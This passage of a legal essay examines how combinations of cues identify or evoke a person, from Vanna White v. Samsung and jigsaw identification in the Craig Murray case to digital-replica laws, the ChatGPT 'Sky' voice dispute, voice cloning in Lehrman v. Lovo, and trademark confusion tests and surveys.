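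Kozinski also argued that a right can have value even if other people can come close to what it protects. A novelist may not copy Scott Turow's *Presumed Innocent*, but may write about an idealistic young prosecutor on trial for a crime he did not commit, even if every reader thinks of Turow's book. Kozinski described intellectual property law as protecting only against specific kinds of taking and leaving the rest for other people to build on. He thought the law had deliberately allowed the tenth method, which the majority had treated as a loophole.

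The cue-removal test is a good way to find out which details matter, but Kozinski ran it only as a thought experiment. An experimenter could show one group of readers the advertisement without the board and another group the board with a brunette beside it, then ask each group whom they thought of. The first group's answers would show whether readers need the board to think of White, and the second group's would show whether the board alone is enough.

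### Multiplying the odds

A calculation with invented figures makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose that, before seeing any details, a reader puts the odds that an advertisement refers to White at 1 to 1,000,000. Each cue has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the cue is in advertisements that refer to White than in those that do not. In this example, the ratio is 10 for the costume, 100 for turning letters and 100,000 for the set.

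Assume also that the cues are independent. This means that, among advertisements that refer to White, one cue makes another neither more nor less common, and that the same is true among all other advertisements. The reader can then multiply the starting odds by each ratio:

1/1,000,000 × 10 × 100 × 100,000 = 100

The odds are now 100 to 1 that the picture refers to White. Leaving out a cue means leaving out its ratio.

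| Cues in the picture | Odds that it refers to White | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Costume, turning letters and set | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| Turning letters and set | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| Costume and set | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Set alone | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| Costume and turning letters | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |

On these figures, Kozinski was right about the board, because removing it reduces the probability from 99 per cent to 0.1 per cent, while removing the costume hardly changes it. But he was wrong that anybody standing beside the board would evoke White, since the set alone leaves the odds at 10 to 1 against her. If the ratio for the set were 10,000,000, the set alone would make the odds 10 to 1 in her favour, and he would be right about that too. Nobody measured this ratio, and the disagreement is partly about its size.

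The majority was right that weak cues can add up. With no other cues, a blond wig and a gown would raise the probability only from 1 in a million to 1 in a hundred thousand, which no reader would notice. Added to the set, the same costume raises it from 9 to 50 per cent. A rule-writer who tests cues separately, and clears each one that is too weak to identify anyone, will therefore miss combinations that identify a person with near certainty.

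The assumption of independence is doubtful here. A hostess on the *Wheel of Fortune* set turns letters, so a reader who has already noticed the set learns little from the letter-turning. If the ratio for that cue falls from 100 to 2 once the set is in view, the final odds are only 2 to 1. Multiplying the original ratios would count much of the same evidence twice. Cues can also strengthen each other. The number 23 strongly suggests Michael Jordan on a red basketball shirt but not on a front door.

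The ratios also depend on the audience. For a reader who has never seen *Wheel of Fortune*, the set is just a board with letters, and its ratio is close to 1. That reader's odds are about 1 to 1,000 even when every cue is present. The majority's Jordan example avoids this difficulty by placing the commercial during basketball games, where most viewers know the player.

Even perfect figures would not settle the legal dispute. If readers were 99 per cent sure whom Samsung had in mind, Alarcon would still say that they knew they were looking at a robot, and Kozinski would still say that most of the evidence came from a set that belonged to somebody else. The majority would reply that the law protects the money a celebrity can earn from being recognised, however an advertiser brings her to mind.

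### Parody and the anchor from Reno

Kozinski's other objections were about the people who would have to obey the rule, starting with parodists. Nobody can make a mock *Star Wars* without a mock Luke Skywalker, he pointed out, and a mock Luke Skywalker will remind people of Mark Hamill, who played him. Copyright law lets people make some parodies without permission and lets the film's owner license others, but under the new ruling every actor in the film might be able to stop either kind. Kozinski mentioned that Adam West, who had played Batman on television, had already sued over a Batman commercial whose makers had a licence from the character's owner.

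The majority answered in a footnote that constitutional protection for free speech would defeat most publicity claims against parodies, but that advertisements get less protection, and Samsung was using its joke to sell video recorders. Goodwin wrote that the difference between a parody and a knock-off is "the difference between fun ...". Kozinski replied that *Saturday Night Live* also mocks celebrities for profit, because it does so to sell advertising time. He accepted that the law can restrict advertising more than other speech, but complained that the majority had not checked whether a narrower restriction would be enough.

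Kozinski's remaining objection was that advertisers cannot predict whom their commercials will remind people of. Suppose a company makes a commercial in Florida with a character who happens to remind people in Reno, Nevada, of a local television anchor who lives in California, and the company has never heard of him. Accident was no defence under California's common law, so on Kozinski's reading the company would have to pay.

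This is a serious problem for any effect rule with no fixed audience, but it has little to do with Samsung's case, because its agency deliberately chose a wig and dress to resemble White's. A court could protect the company in Florida by asking whether the advertiser knew, or should have known, whom the audience would think of. That test would not help Samsung, but an honest advertiser would no longer have to predict whom every viewer in Reno might think of.

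### Norm, Cliff and the Three Stooges

The conflict Kozinski had predicted between actors and the owners of their characters soon reached his own court. In *Wendt v. Host International* (1997), a company ran airport bars modelled on the one in the television comedy *Cheers*, under a licence from Paramount, which owned the show. It furnished the bars with two animated robots named Hank and Bob, one heavily built and the other in a postman's uniform. George Wendt and John Ratzenberger, who had played the regular customers Norm and Cliff, sued. The company said the robots represented the characters, which it had paid to use.

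The Ninth Circuit sent the case to trial, holding that an actor who plays a fictional character keeps the right to control his own likeness, and that a jury should decide whether the robots looked like the two men. In one respect the ruling was more cautious than the one in White's case, since the actors' claim depended on physical resemblance and not merely on a bar that reminded people of them. But it left the company in an awkward position, because viewers know Norm only with Wendt's face and figure, and a robot that looks nothing like Wendt will hardly be recognisable as Norm. Kozinski dissented again when his colleagues refused to rehear the case.

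In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled that a parody made for profit can still be fair use, the copyright doctrine that permits some copying without consent. The rap group 2 Live Crew had recorded a crude version of Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman", and a lower court had held its commercial purpose against it. The Supreme Court accepted that a parodist must borrow enough for the audience to recognise the target. It also said that satire needs a better reason for borrowing than parody does, because satire uses the work to comment on something else rather than on the work itself.

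*Campbell* undermines the simple contrast between fun and profit, but it is a copyright decision and does not directly limit the right of publicity. It also might not have protected Samsung, because the court said that a parody used to advertise a product deserves less indulgence than one sold for its own sake. It is also debatable whether the robot was making fun of White or using her fame for a joke about how long video recorders last.

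California's Supreme Court addressed the right of publicity in *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001). Saderup had drawn the comedy act the Three Stooges in charcoal and sold the picture on prints and T-shirts. The court asked whether his work was transformative, meaning that he had used the celebrities' likenesses as raw material for something substantially his own. It ruled against him because the portrait was skilful but conventional, and its value came mainly from the Stooges' fame. Two years later the same court protected a comic book with two half-human, half-worm villains called the Autumn brothers. The villains plainly evoked the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter, but the court found that the artists had turned the musicians' likenesses into something new.

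This test may allow a work that strongly evokes a person even when it would prohibit a faithful portrait, so it gives cartoonists and parodists much more room than a ban on evocation would. But the test is for expressive works and gives advertisers little help. It also doesn't help the company in Florida, which had never heard of the Reno anchor and so could hardly claim to have transformed the anchor's likeness.

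### Pieces spread across publications

All the cues in White's case were in one picture, but separate publications can also supply them one at a time. Suppose a court withholds the name of a witness in a town of 20,000 adults. One newspaper reports that she teaches there, which leaves 200 people. Another names the school, which leaves 20. A third mentions that she moved from Wales last year, and only one of the 20 did. No single report identifies her to a stranger, but anybody who reads all three can work out who she is. Lawyers and journalists call this jigsaw identification.

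A Scottish court judged a real case of this after the trial of Alex Salmond, a former First Minister of Scotland. In March 2020 a jury acquitted him of all the sexual offences he was charged with. During the trial the court had banned publication of the names of the women who had accused him, and of any information likely to identify them. Craig Murray, a former diplomat who wrote about the trial on his website, did not name the women but published details about some of their jobs and connections. Prosecutors accused him of contempt of court.

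In *Her Majesty's Advocate against Craig Murray* (2021), the High Court of Justiciary quoted an English judge who had said that assembling a 500-piece jigsaw of Neuschwanstein, the Bavarian castle, is very different from assembling a 12-piece jigsaw of Peppa Pig. The court thought the Salmond case was closer to the Peppa Pig jigsaw, because the public already knew when and where the alleged offences had taken place, and that the women had probably had some connection with the First Minister. Readers started with a small group of possible people rather than a million, so a cue that raised the odds only modestly could be enough to identify someone.

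The judges also decided that "likely" meant "the real risk, the real danger, the real chance" of identification, a phrase they took from an earlier case. Identification did not have to be more probable than not. On that standard, a detail that left five candidates might be forbidden even though a reader who guessed would usually be wrong. The threshold is low because the harm is serious and irreversible. A woman who has reported a sexual offence may face abuse if one reader in five works out her name, whereas a film star loses little if one viewer in five takes a robot for her.

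The judges applied this standard to each article. Details that fitted only a small number of people breached the order. Giving a detail of one woman's appearance and the name of her line manager did not breach it, because the manager was responsible for more than thirty people. The judges also read later articles together with Murray's earlier ones, which were still on his website, and treated other outlets' publication of the same information as irrelevant. They found him in contempt over material that could identify four women.

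Prosecutors said that typing certain details into a search engine would produce a woman's name. Murray disputed this, and said that in one instance the search led to someone else. The judges noted that a search may give different results at different times, and did not accept the prosecutors' claims. Murray's lawyers did not rely on a poll, or on statements from readers who had failed to identify anyone, because both sides agreed that the test was objective. The judges therefore used the nature of the details and the size of the group to estimate what readers could work out.

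Murray's lawyers argued that information should count only if it would identify a woman to the public in general, not just to her colleagues. They lost on this point at first, and again in the High Court of Justiciary's *Petition to the nobile officium by Craig Murray against Her Majesty's Advocate* (2022). The appeal judges said that the order had to prevent identification at least within the community where a woman lived or worked. Colleagues already know many related facts, so they can recognise someone from a detail that would mean nothing to a stranger, and they may be the people she least wants to find out. The judges added that in this case the risk went well beyond colleagues, because comments under the articles showed that some members of the public had identified women from what Murray wrote.

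The lawyers also raised a version of Kozinski's worry about Reno, arguing that a journalist cannot know which other pieces of the jigsaw readers have. The appeal judges answered that the order was clear, with "nothing difficult to understand" in it. The order's aim was clear, but a careful reporter still could not tell from it whether a harmless-looking job title, combined with what some reader already knew, would identify someone. Like Samsung, Murray was poorly placed to make the argument. He had urged readers to read one article "between the lines", and the judges found that he had deliberately set out to let people work out who the women were. They upheld his eight-month prison sentence, of which he had served about four months.

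A later Scottish law, the *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025*, forbids anyone to publish information about a person that is likely to lead to her being identified as a victim of certain offences. It lists examples, including her name, address, school, workplace and picture. The list gives publishers some guidance, but the ban also covers any other information likely to identify her. An official copy of the provision, *Sexual offences cases* (2025), carried the label "Prospective", meaning the provision was not yet in force.

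The Act also gives publishers a defence if they did not know, suspect or have reason to suspect that they were publishing identifying information. This would protect a reporter who could not have known about the missing detail, but not a writer who expected readers to find it.

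## Laws limited to name, face and voice

Many laws on the commercial use of people's identities forbid advertisers to use someone's name, picture or voice without consent, but let them remind the public of that person in other ways. Scotland's new Act has a similar list but also bans the use of other identifying information. Judge Kozinski wanted something close to the narrower rule in Vanna White's case.

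### The lists in California and New York

California's *Civil Code section 3344*, which did not cover Samsung's robot, protects a person's "name, voice, signature, photograph, or likeness" on products and in advertising. Someone who knowingly uses one of them without consent owes at least $750, plus the profits from the use. News, sports broadcasts and political campaigns need no consent. A photograph counts only if the person in it is "readily identifiable", meaning a viewer can reasonably tell with the naked eye that it shows the person complaining. Courts had to define "likeness" because the section does not.

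In the 1950s Maila Nurmi presented horror films on Los Angeles television as Vampira, a pale woman with long black hair and a tight black dress. Cassandra Peterson began presenting horror films there in the 1980s as Elvira, who had similar hair and a similar dress. Nurmi sued, and in *Nurmi v. Peterson* (1989) a federal court ruled that a likeness is an actual representation of a person's appearance, not just a close resemblance. Elvira might well have reminded viewers of Vampira, but Peterson was showing her own face rather than Nurmi's.

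California allows common-law claims beyond section 3344, as Midler's and White's cases showed, so an advertiser who read only the statute would underestimate the risk.

New York's list is a better example of the design because the state has no common-law right of privacy that supplements it. In 1902 its highest court rejected a claim by a girl whose photograph a flour company had used on about 25,000 advertisements. The legislature responded the next year with a deliberately narrow statute, now sections 50 and 51 of the Civil Rights Law. The statute requires advertisers and traders to get written consent before using a living person's name, portrait, picture or voice.

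The actress Lindsay Lohan sued the makers of *Grand Theft Auto V*, a video game set in an imitation of Southern California, in a case that tested what counts as a "portrait". In one optional scene, the player meets Lacey Jonas, an "actress slash singer" who is hiding from photographers. Other artwork, some of it on billboards, showed a blonde woman in a red bikini taking a selfie, and a police officer searching the same woman, who wore a fedora and large sunglasses. Lohan said that Jonas was her lookalike and that the pictures together evoked her.

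Judge Fahey (2018), in *Lohan v Take-Two Interactive Software, Inc*, wrote for New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, that a computer-generated figure can be a portrait, although digital technology did not exist when the legislature chose the word. But the court dismissed the case because nobody could reasonably identify Lohan from pictures of a generic "beach-going young woman". Her voice claim also failed because the game's makers said they had not used her voice, and she replied only that the game had copied her "voice resemblance and accent". On the same day, the New York Court of Appeals (2018) rejected a similar claim by Karen Gravano over another character in the game.

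Fahey considered the "quality and quantity" of a picture's identifiable characteristics to decide whether it could be a portrait of Lohan. Under that test, small cues can add up. The test came from a 1984 case about an advertisement that showed a naked mother and daughter from behind. The woman's husband had recognised them, and the court held that a jury could find them identifiable from details such as their hair, build and posture. But these were all features of their bodies. Jonas's career and her trouble with photographers might have made players think of Lohan, but they didn't make the drawing look like her.

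New York courts have been more willing to protect people against lookalikes than the court in Nurmi's case. In 1984 one stopped a Dior advertisement in which a secretary who resembled Jacqueline Onassis posed as her. The outcomes may differ partly because readers were supposed to take the secretary for Onassis, whereas Peterson appeared as a character with her own name.

### Laws against digital replicas

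AI has made it easy to produce a convincing copy of someone's face or voice, and lawmakers have responded with new definitions. Some cover only realistic copies, while others cover anything that makes the person "readily identifiable", a much lower threshold that even a simple cartoon of a politician can meet.

Tennessee chose the lower threshold for voices. The Tennessee General Assembly's *ELVIS Act* (2024), short for Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security, protects a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it contains the person's actual voice or a simulation. The definition doesn't require realism or a computer, so it would probably cover the singer who imitated Midler. It is less clear whether the act covers someone whose normal speaking voice sounds like a star's, because "simulation" suggests an attempt to copy.

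The Act exempts news, commentary, satire, parody and fleeting uses, but only as far as the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech, already protects them, so the exemption gives a parodist little new protection. Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Redline Elvis Act* (2024), which marks the changes to the old law, shows that the earlier exemption for news had no First Amendment condition. The same website, in *Tennessee Legislature Sends Right of Publicity Bill to Governor’s Desk*, criticised the bill for greatly expanding liability while reducing the exemptions. The old statute mainly covered advertising, but the new one covers anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public, knowing that the person did not authorise it.

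The US Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a federal bill, has a narrower definition of a copy. It defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that is readily identifiable as someone's voice or visual likeness. This excludes human impersonators and Samsung's robot, which wasn't a realistic likeness of Vanna White. But the definition doesn't require the developer to have used recordings of the person, so a synthetic voice made from a soundalike could qualify if listeners readily identified it as the star's. A company would be liable only if it knew the voice was an unauthorised replica or deliberately avoided finding out.

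The bill exempts news, documentaries, satire, parody and fleeting uses, unless the replica is sexually explicit. A documentary also loses its exemption if the replica falsely suggests that the person took part. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported that the committee advanced the bill on 18 June 2026. The committee sent an amended text to the full Senate six days later.

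New York and California both have separate provisions for the dead. New York's, according to HHR Art Law's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025), covers certain digital replicas of deceased professional performers. The version that took effect in 2021 required a performance so realistic that a reasonable observer would believe the performer had given it. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1836* (2024) added digital replicas to the state's law on dead celebrities. One draft covered only copies that a layperson could not readily distinguish from the authentic voice or likeness. The final text required a highly realistic copy that is readily identifiable, much like the federal bill. A good but slightly metallic imitation of a dead singer might therefore fall under the final text but not the draft.

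Denmark's government proposed a similar rule in 2025 as an amendment to its copyright law. It would let people object when someone publishes a realistic, digitally generated imitation of their personal characteristics, such as appearance or voice. The proposal exempts satire and parody unless the imitation amounts to seriously harmful misinformation.

| Law or proposal | Must the copy be realistic? | Can it cover a human imitator? | Does it exempt parody? | Status |
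|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | No | Yes, for voices | Where the First Amendment protects it | In force since July 2024 |
| Federal NO FAKES bill | Yes | No | Yes, unless sexually explicit | Sent to the full Senate in June 2026 |
| New York, living people | No, but recognisable | Yes, for lookalikes | Courts usually exempt satire and humour | In force since 1903 |
| New York, dead performers (2021 text) | Yes | No | Yes | In force since 2021 |
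| California, digital replicas of the dead | Yes | No | Yes | In force since January 2025 |
| Denmark, 2025 proposal | Yes | No | Yes, unless seriously harmful misinformation | Government proposal |

An exemption for parody helps only if the people who enforce the law apply it. Under the federal bill, a website that receives a valid complaint about a replica must remove it as soon as is feasible to be sure of avoiding liability. If the complaint concerns a comedian's parody, deleting it is safer for the website than risking a lawsuit while it studies the joke. In *Tell Congress*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Trendacosta (2026) objects that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship instead of addressing the real privacy harms of AI replicas. The realism requirement reduces the risk of wrongful removal for drawings and stage impressions,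 but not for a parody that uses a convincing synthetic voice.

### The voice called Sky

In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a new version of ChatGPT that could hold spoken conversations. One of its voices, Sky, reminded many listeners of Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced an AI companion in the 2013 film *Her*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had twice asked Johansson to voice ChatGPT, and on the day of the launch he posted one word, "her". Johansson called the resemblance "eerily similar". OpenAI stopped offering Sky on 19 May, and no court ruled on the matter.

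OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) gives a timeline that makes deliberate copying less likely. OpenAI issued the casting call on 10 May 2023 and received more than 400 submissions. The five chosen actors recorded their voices in June and July, before Altman first approached Johansson in September. The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* supports this account with documents and interviews. Its reporters heard brief recordings of the voice test by Sky's actress and thought her natural voice sounded identical to Sky.

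At the request of the American broadcaster NPR, researchers at Arizona State University used AI models to compare Sky with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024) reports that Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky than 98 per cent of the others. The models also estimated that the two voices came from vocal tracts of the same length. But Sky was slightly higher and more expressive than Johansson's voice, which was slightly breathier. The models also often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as closer to Sky than Johansson was. Visar Berisha, who led the analysis, concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical". IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match* (2024) reports that another comparison found no match.

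The 98 per cent figure leaves about 12 of the 600 actresses, so the sound of Sky could narrow the field without singling out Johansson. But listeners had other cues that pointed to her and not to Hathaway or Russell. Sky was an AI assistant, Johansson had played one, and Altman had named the film. The laboratory measured how similar the voices were and did not ask people whom they thought of, so it could not separate the effect of the voice from that of the film. An experimenter could do so by playing short clips to people who did not know where they came from.

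Under a law that protects only voices, the film and Altman's post should not affect whether Sky's voice counts as Johansson's, though they could help show what OpenAI intended. The lawyers who spoke to The Washington Post disagreed about the strength of her case. Mitch Glazier, head of the American recording industry's trade association, compared her case to Midler's and thought it might be strong. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, said that a jury would probably have to decide whether the voice was identifiable as Johansson's, but that Altman's post and his late approach to her would need explaining.

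The actress behind Sky also had an interest in the result. She said the criticism sometimes felt personal because it was "just my natural voice", and that people who knew her well had never compared her to Johansson. If resemblance alone were enough to break the law, a famous actress could stop a less famous one from selling recordings of her own ordinary speech. A law limited to deliberate imitation would protect the less famous actress, but it would require evidence of what the company intended.

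### Two cloned voices with invented names

The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued Lovo, a company that sells synthetic voices. According to their lawsuit, people working for Lovo hired them anonymously through a freelancing website. Lehrman received $1,200 for recordings that he understood were for academic research, and Sage received $400 for what she was told were test scripts. Lehrman later heard a podcast narrated in what seemed to be his voice. Lovo was selling his voice under the name Kyle Snow and Sage's under the name Sally Coleman.

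In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, Judge Oetken (2025) rejected Lovo's argument that New York's statute did not cover synthetic copies of living people's voices. Lovo had argued that the legislature left out the living, since it expressly protected dead performers against digital replicas. HHR Art Law had also written, six months before the ruling, that nothing in the statute prohibited such copies. Oetken reasoned that New York's courts had already accepted computer-generated images of living people as portraits before the legislature protected dead performers, and that "voice" is if anything a broader word than "picture" because it does not imply a particular medium.

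The invented names did not help Lovo either. Courts had often dismissed claims about fictional characters that shared a few traits with a real person, but Lovo had allegedly copied whole voices. Oetken said that copying only someone's tone or pitch would not be enough under the statute. This distinction is sensible, though he acknowledged that a voice might be understood as an amalgam of such traits. The problem of combined cues therefore arises even within a single item on the list. If a developer copies the tone, accent and rhythm of Lehrman's voice but changes the pitch, someone still has to decide whether the result is his voice.

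The judge dismissed the trademark claims and most of the copyright claims. Copyright in a recording does not prevent others from imitating its sounds, and he thought that trademark protection for the actors' voices would threaten newcomers who happened to sound like them. Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor, doubts in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (2025) that New York's statute, which covers the use of the voices in advertising, also covers their sale. If she is right, the actors could recover for Lovo's promotional videos but perhaps not for its sale of their voices.

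The ruling decided only that the lawsuit could continue, so the judge assumed the actors' account was true. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that he paused the case in May 2026 after Lovo filed for bankruptcy.

### What a list leaves free

An illustrator in New York who wants to mock young celebrities can draw a blonde in a bikini without guessing which actress each viewer will think of or having to prove that the drawing is a parody. But the statute gives imperfect notice of what it covers. Nobody reading the word "portrait" in 1903 could have predicted a ruling on video games, and lawyers in 2025 disagreed about how the statute applied to cloned voices. These are ordinary cases of open texture, and each ruling settles many later cases.

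Laws limited to name, face and voice work best against counterfeits. Someone with a convincing copy of Lehrman's voice can make him seem to say things he never said, or use the copy for jobs he might have had, and in both cases the harm comes from the copied voice. These laws work less well against an advertiser who profits from somebody's fame by using cues the law doesn't list.

Robert Burck performs in Times Square as the Naked Cowboy, wearing only a white hat, boots and underpants and carrying a guitar. The confectionery company Mars showed a blue M&M in the same outfit on a video billboard there. Anyone who knew Burck's act would have thought of him, but in *Burck v. Mars* (2008) a federal judge dismissed his claim under New York's civil rights statute because it protects a living person's portrait, not a character he performs. The judge let Burck pursue a separate claim that passers-by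 would think he had endorsed the sweets.

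## Testing whether the public is confused

Burck's remaining claim against Mars depended on whether passers-by believed he had agreed to advertise the sweets. A tourist who saw the blue M&M and only thought of the Naked Cowboy was not mistaken. The usual test in trademark law is likelihood of confusion, which means that buyers would probably be mistaken about who made or endorsed a product. This is an effect rule, since a name, a costume or a tune can all cause the mistake, but the effect is much narrower than evocation. European law on protected product names, by contrast, can forbid an evocation that confuses nobody.

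A survey in an American case from the 1980s measured both effects. Franklyn Novak sold T-shirts protesting against nuclear weapons, with the words "Mutant of Omaha" and a drawing that mimicked the logo of the insurer Mutual of Omaha. In the insurer's survey, 42 per cent of people said the company came to mind when they saw a shirt, but only about 10 per cent of the whole sample thought the company went along with it. Only the 10 per cent would count in a test for confusion, although a ban on evocation would have taken in the full 42 per cent.

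### Eight factors and a robot

Judges seldom have figures like these, so American appeals courts use lists of factors instead. The Ninth Circuit's list of eight, called the Sleekcraft factors, comes from a 1979 dispute between the makers of Slickcraft and Sleekcraft boats. The court applied them to Vanna White's claim that readers of Samsung's robot advertisement would think she endorsed its video recorders. In a claim like hers, the "mark" is the celebrity's public identity and the "goods" are whatever made her famous.

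| Factor | How the majority applied it | Did it favour White? |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the mark | The public knew White well | Yes |
| Relatedness of the goods | She was famous for television, and the advertisement suggested recording her show | Yes |
| Similarity of the marks | The details identified White, but the figure was clearly a robot | Both ways |
| Actual confusion | White had no evidence of any | No |
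| Marketing channels | The advertisement ran in magazines, where White had appeared in the same pose | Yes |
| Care taken by buyers | People do not think hard about who endorses video recorders | Yes |
| Defendant's intent | A jury could find that Samsung wanted readers to believe White endorsed it | Yes |
| Likely expansion into new products | The majority thought this did not apply to endorsements | Neither way |

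Similarity was evidence both for and against confusion, because the picture clearly evoked White but didn't pass for her. But a reader could know that the figure was a robot and still believe that White had willingly let the advertisement use her fame. The majority found a reason for that belief in the rest of the campaign. Another advertisement in the series joked that the talk-show host Morton Downey Jr. would run for president, and Samsung had paid him to appear. Readers who correctly assumed that Downey had agreed might assume the same about White.

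Judge Alarcon, dissenting, thought the robot's crude metal face mattered far more than its wig or jewellery. He saw no need to apply the eight-factor test to two things so obviously different, and pointed out that the same court had found that "Bagzilla" rubbish bags did not infringe Godzilla's name. This doesn't fully answer the majority, because mistaking a robot for White is different from thinking White approved of it. His complaint about evidence is stronger. White had not produced one reader who was deceived, and Alarcon believed she needed proof of actual deception to win damages. The majority, though, decided only that her claim should go to a jury.

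### Which factors decide cases

A list of eight factors leaves judges to decide how much each one counts. *An Empirical Study of the Multifactor Tests for Trademark Infringement* (Beebe, 2006) examines what judges do in practice, using 331 opinions from 2000 to 2004 in which federal trial judges applied such a list. The main analysis covers 192 opinions in which a judge either ruled on a temporary order before trial or decided the case without a jury.

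The similarity of the marks alone predicted the winner in 90 per cent of the 192 opinions, and adding the relatedness of the goods raised this to 96 per cent. Beebe also sorted the opinions by five factors in turn. The defendant won in all 71 opinions where the judge did not find that similarity favoured confusion. Of the other 121, the trademark owner won in all 65 where the judge found that the defendant had meant to confuse buyers. Evidence of actual confusion accounted for another 21 wins for owners. Relatedness and the strength of the mark then predicted 29 of the last 35 results.

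The remaining factors usually pointed to the same result, especially when the owner won. In 28 of the 78 opinions that found confusion before trial, every factor the judge weighed supported that finding. Beebe calls this "stampeding" and suggests that judges decide the result on a few important factors, then adjust the others to fit. One minor factor is whether the owner is likely to "bridge the gap" by expanding into the defendant's market. In 44 opinions the judge called this factor irrelevant, usually because the two companies already competed. In 20 of those, the judge still counted it in the owner's favour, reasoning that there was no gap to bridge.

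Some of the agreement between factors must be genuine, since similar names on similar goods do confuse people. Beebe also warns that the sorting need not match the order in which judges reasoned. A judge writes an opinion to justify a decision, so it is hard to tell from the text whether a finding led to the result or followed from it.

Judges found bad faith in 102 of the 331 opinions. In 58 of these, they inferred it at least partly from the similarity of the marks and the defendant's knowledge of the older one, so they counted similarity twice, once as a factor and again as evidence of intent. Beebe objects that a dishonest plan doesn't prove that any shopper was deceived, and thinks courts that want to punish dishonesty should do so openly. An intention to evoke somebody proves even less. Samsung's agency chose the wig to resemble White's hair, but an advertiser has the same reason to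 do that whether it wants readers to get a joke or to be deceived.

In six of the 71 opinions that defendants won on similarity, the judge had not found that the factor favored either side. The Ninth Circuit majority treated the robot in roughly the same way. Six opinions are few, and White only had to show that her case should go to trial, but a judge deciding the case alone might well have ruled for Samsung.

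Newer studies confirm that a few factors largely determine the outcome, though their findings on intent differ. In *Trademark Confusion Revealed*, Lim (2022) examined 188 cases from 2016 to 2021. When judges found that intent favoured the trademark owner, the owner won only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent in Beebe's main sample. Part of that gap may arise because Lim counts final victories separately from procedural ones, such as defeating an attempt to end the case before trial.

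*Doctrine, Data, and the Death of DuPont* (Reichert, 2026) uses AI to analyse more than 4,000 decisions by the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, which hears trademark registration disputes. The board officially considers thirteen factors. A rule that predicts confusion only when similarity and relatedness both favour it was right 99.55 per cent of the time. A statistical model that used all thirteen factors was slightly less accurate than one that used only those two.

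Reichert's finding is less useful for a case like White's. Tushnet points out in comments on an earlier draft (*Reading list and comments*, 2025) that the board compares marks in the abstract, whereas a court hearing an infringement claim considers the whole context in which people encounter them. The board rarely sees evidence of intent or of real customers' mistakes, so its decisions can't show how much such evidence matters in court. Context was vital to White, whose best argument concerned the other advertisements in the series.

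### How a confusion survey works

A survey can measure confusion more directly, by asking people what they believe. Suppose Burck had commissioned one about the blue M&M. The researcher would first decide whose beliefs count, usually those of likely buyers of the defendant's product. Here they might be adults who buy sweets and sometimes walk through Times Square. Interviewing only Burck's fans would exaggerate the confusion, because they would recognise his outfit instantly. The researcher would then randomly assign people to a test group, which sees the real billboard, or a control group, which sees an altered one.

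Lawyers distinguish two main ways of asking the questions, each named after a case. In the 1970s Union Carbide, which made Eveready batteries, sued a company that sold Ever-Ready lamps. Interviewers showed people a picture of a lamp and asked which company it came from, why they thought so, and what else that company made. Hardly anybody named Union Carbide, but more than half mentioned batteries or other Union Carbide products, so they evidently believed the lamp came from the battery company, even if they didn't know its name. An Eveready survey never mentions the older brand, so it works best for brands people already know.

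The other format comes from a dispute between the makers of Squirt, a soft drink, and Seven-Up, which had launched a drink called Quirst. In a Squirt survey, people encounter both brands and then say whether they think the same company or different companies put them out. This can detect confusion about a brand that few people could recall unaided, but it also suggests a comparison that shoppers might never make on their own. If a researcher for Burck showed people Burck's photograph and then the billboard, nearly everyone would notice the connection. It would be fairer to Mars to ask an Eveready question, such as whether anyone besides the maker of the sweets had approved the advertisement, and if so, who.

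The control group is needed because some people guess, and others assume that every advertisement has a celebrity behind it. In this example the control billboard shows the same M&M with a guitar, but in a cowboy's ordinary jeans, shirt and brown hat. Each group has 200 people. In the test group 60 people, or 30 per cent, say that Burck approved the advertisement. In the control group 24 people, or 12 per cent, say the same. The net confusion is the difference:

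30% − 12% = 18%

The 18 per cent is an estimate of the share of people Burck's outfit misled. With groups of this size, chance alone gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 10 to 26 per cent.

The choice of control can change the result even more. If the control M&M wore a business suit, perhaps only 2 per cent of people would name Burck, and net confusion would rise to 28 per cent. If it kept the white hat, boots and underpants and lost only the guitar, perhaps 25 per cent would name him, and net confusion would be 5 per cent. A good control keeps everything that Mars was free to use and changes only what Burck can legitimately object to. The researcher therefore has to decide a legal question before choosing the control, namely whether anyone may put a guitar-playing cowboy on a billboard.

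Bad controls are a problem in real litigation too. Some lawsuits allege dilution, the weakening of a famous mark through uses that need not confuse anyone. In *Testing for Trademark Dilution in Court and in the Lab*, Beebe, Germano and colleagues (2017) ran experiments on the surveys used in such cases and concluded that the surveys had the wrong control and were invalid.

Courts have no fixed threshold for net confusion. As a rough guide, a figure above 25 per cent is strong evidence for the trademark owner, while one below 10 per cent usually helps the defendant. In 1983 a federal appeals court counted 7.6 per cent against Kraft, which had complained that the name of a dressing called Yogowhip was too close to Miracle Whip. Another appeals court had accepted about 15 per cent as support for Exxon's case against a business called Texon, although those respondents had only associated the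 Texon sign with Exxon, and some may just have been reminded of it. The 10 per cent in Novak's case was enough, together with other evidence, to stop him selling the shirts. Burck's 18 per cent would probably help his case but not decide it.

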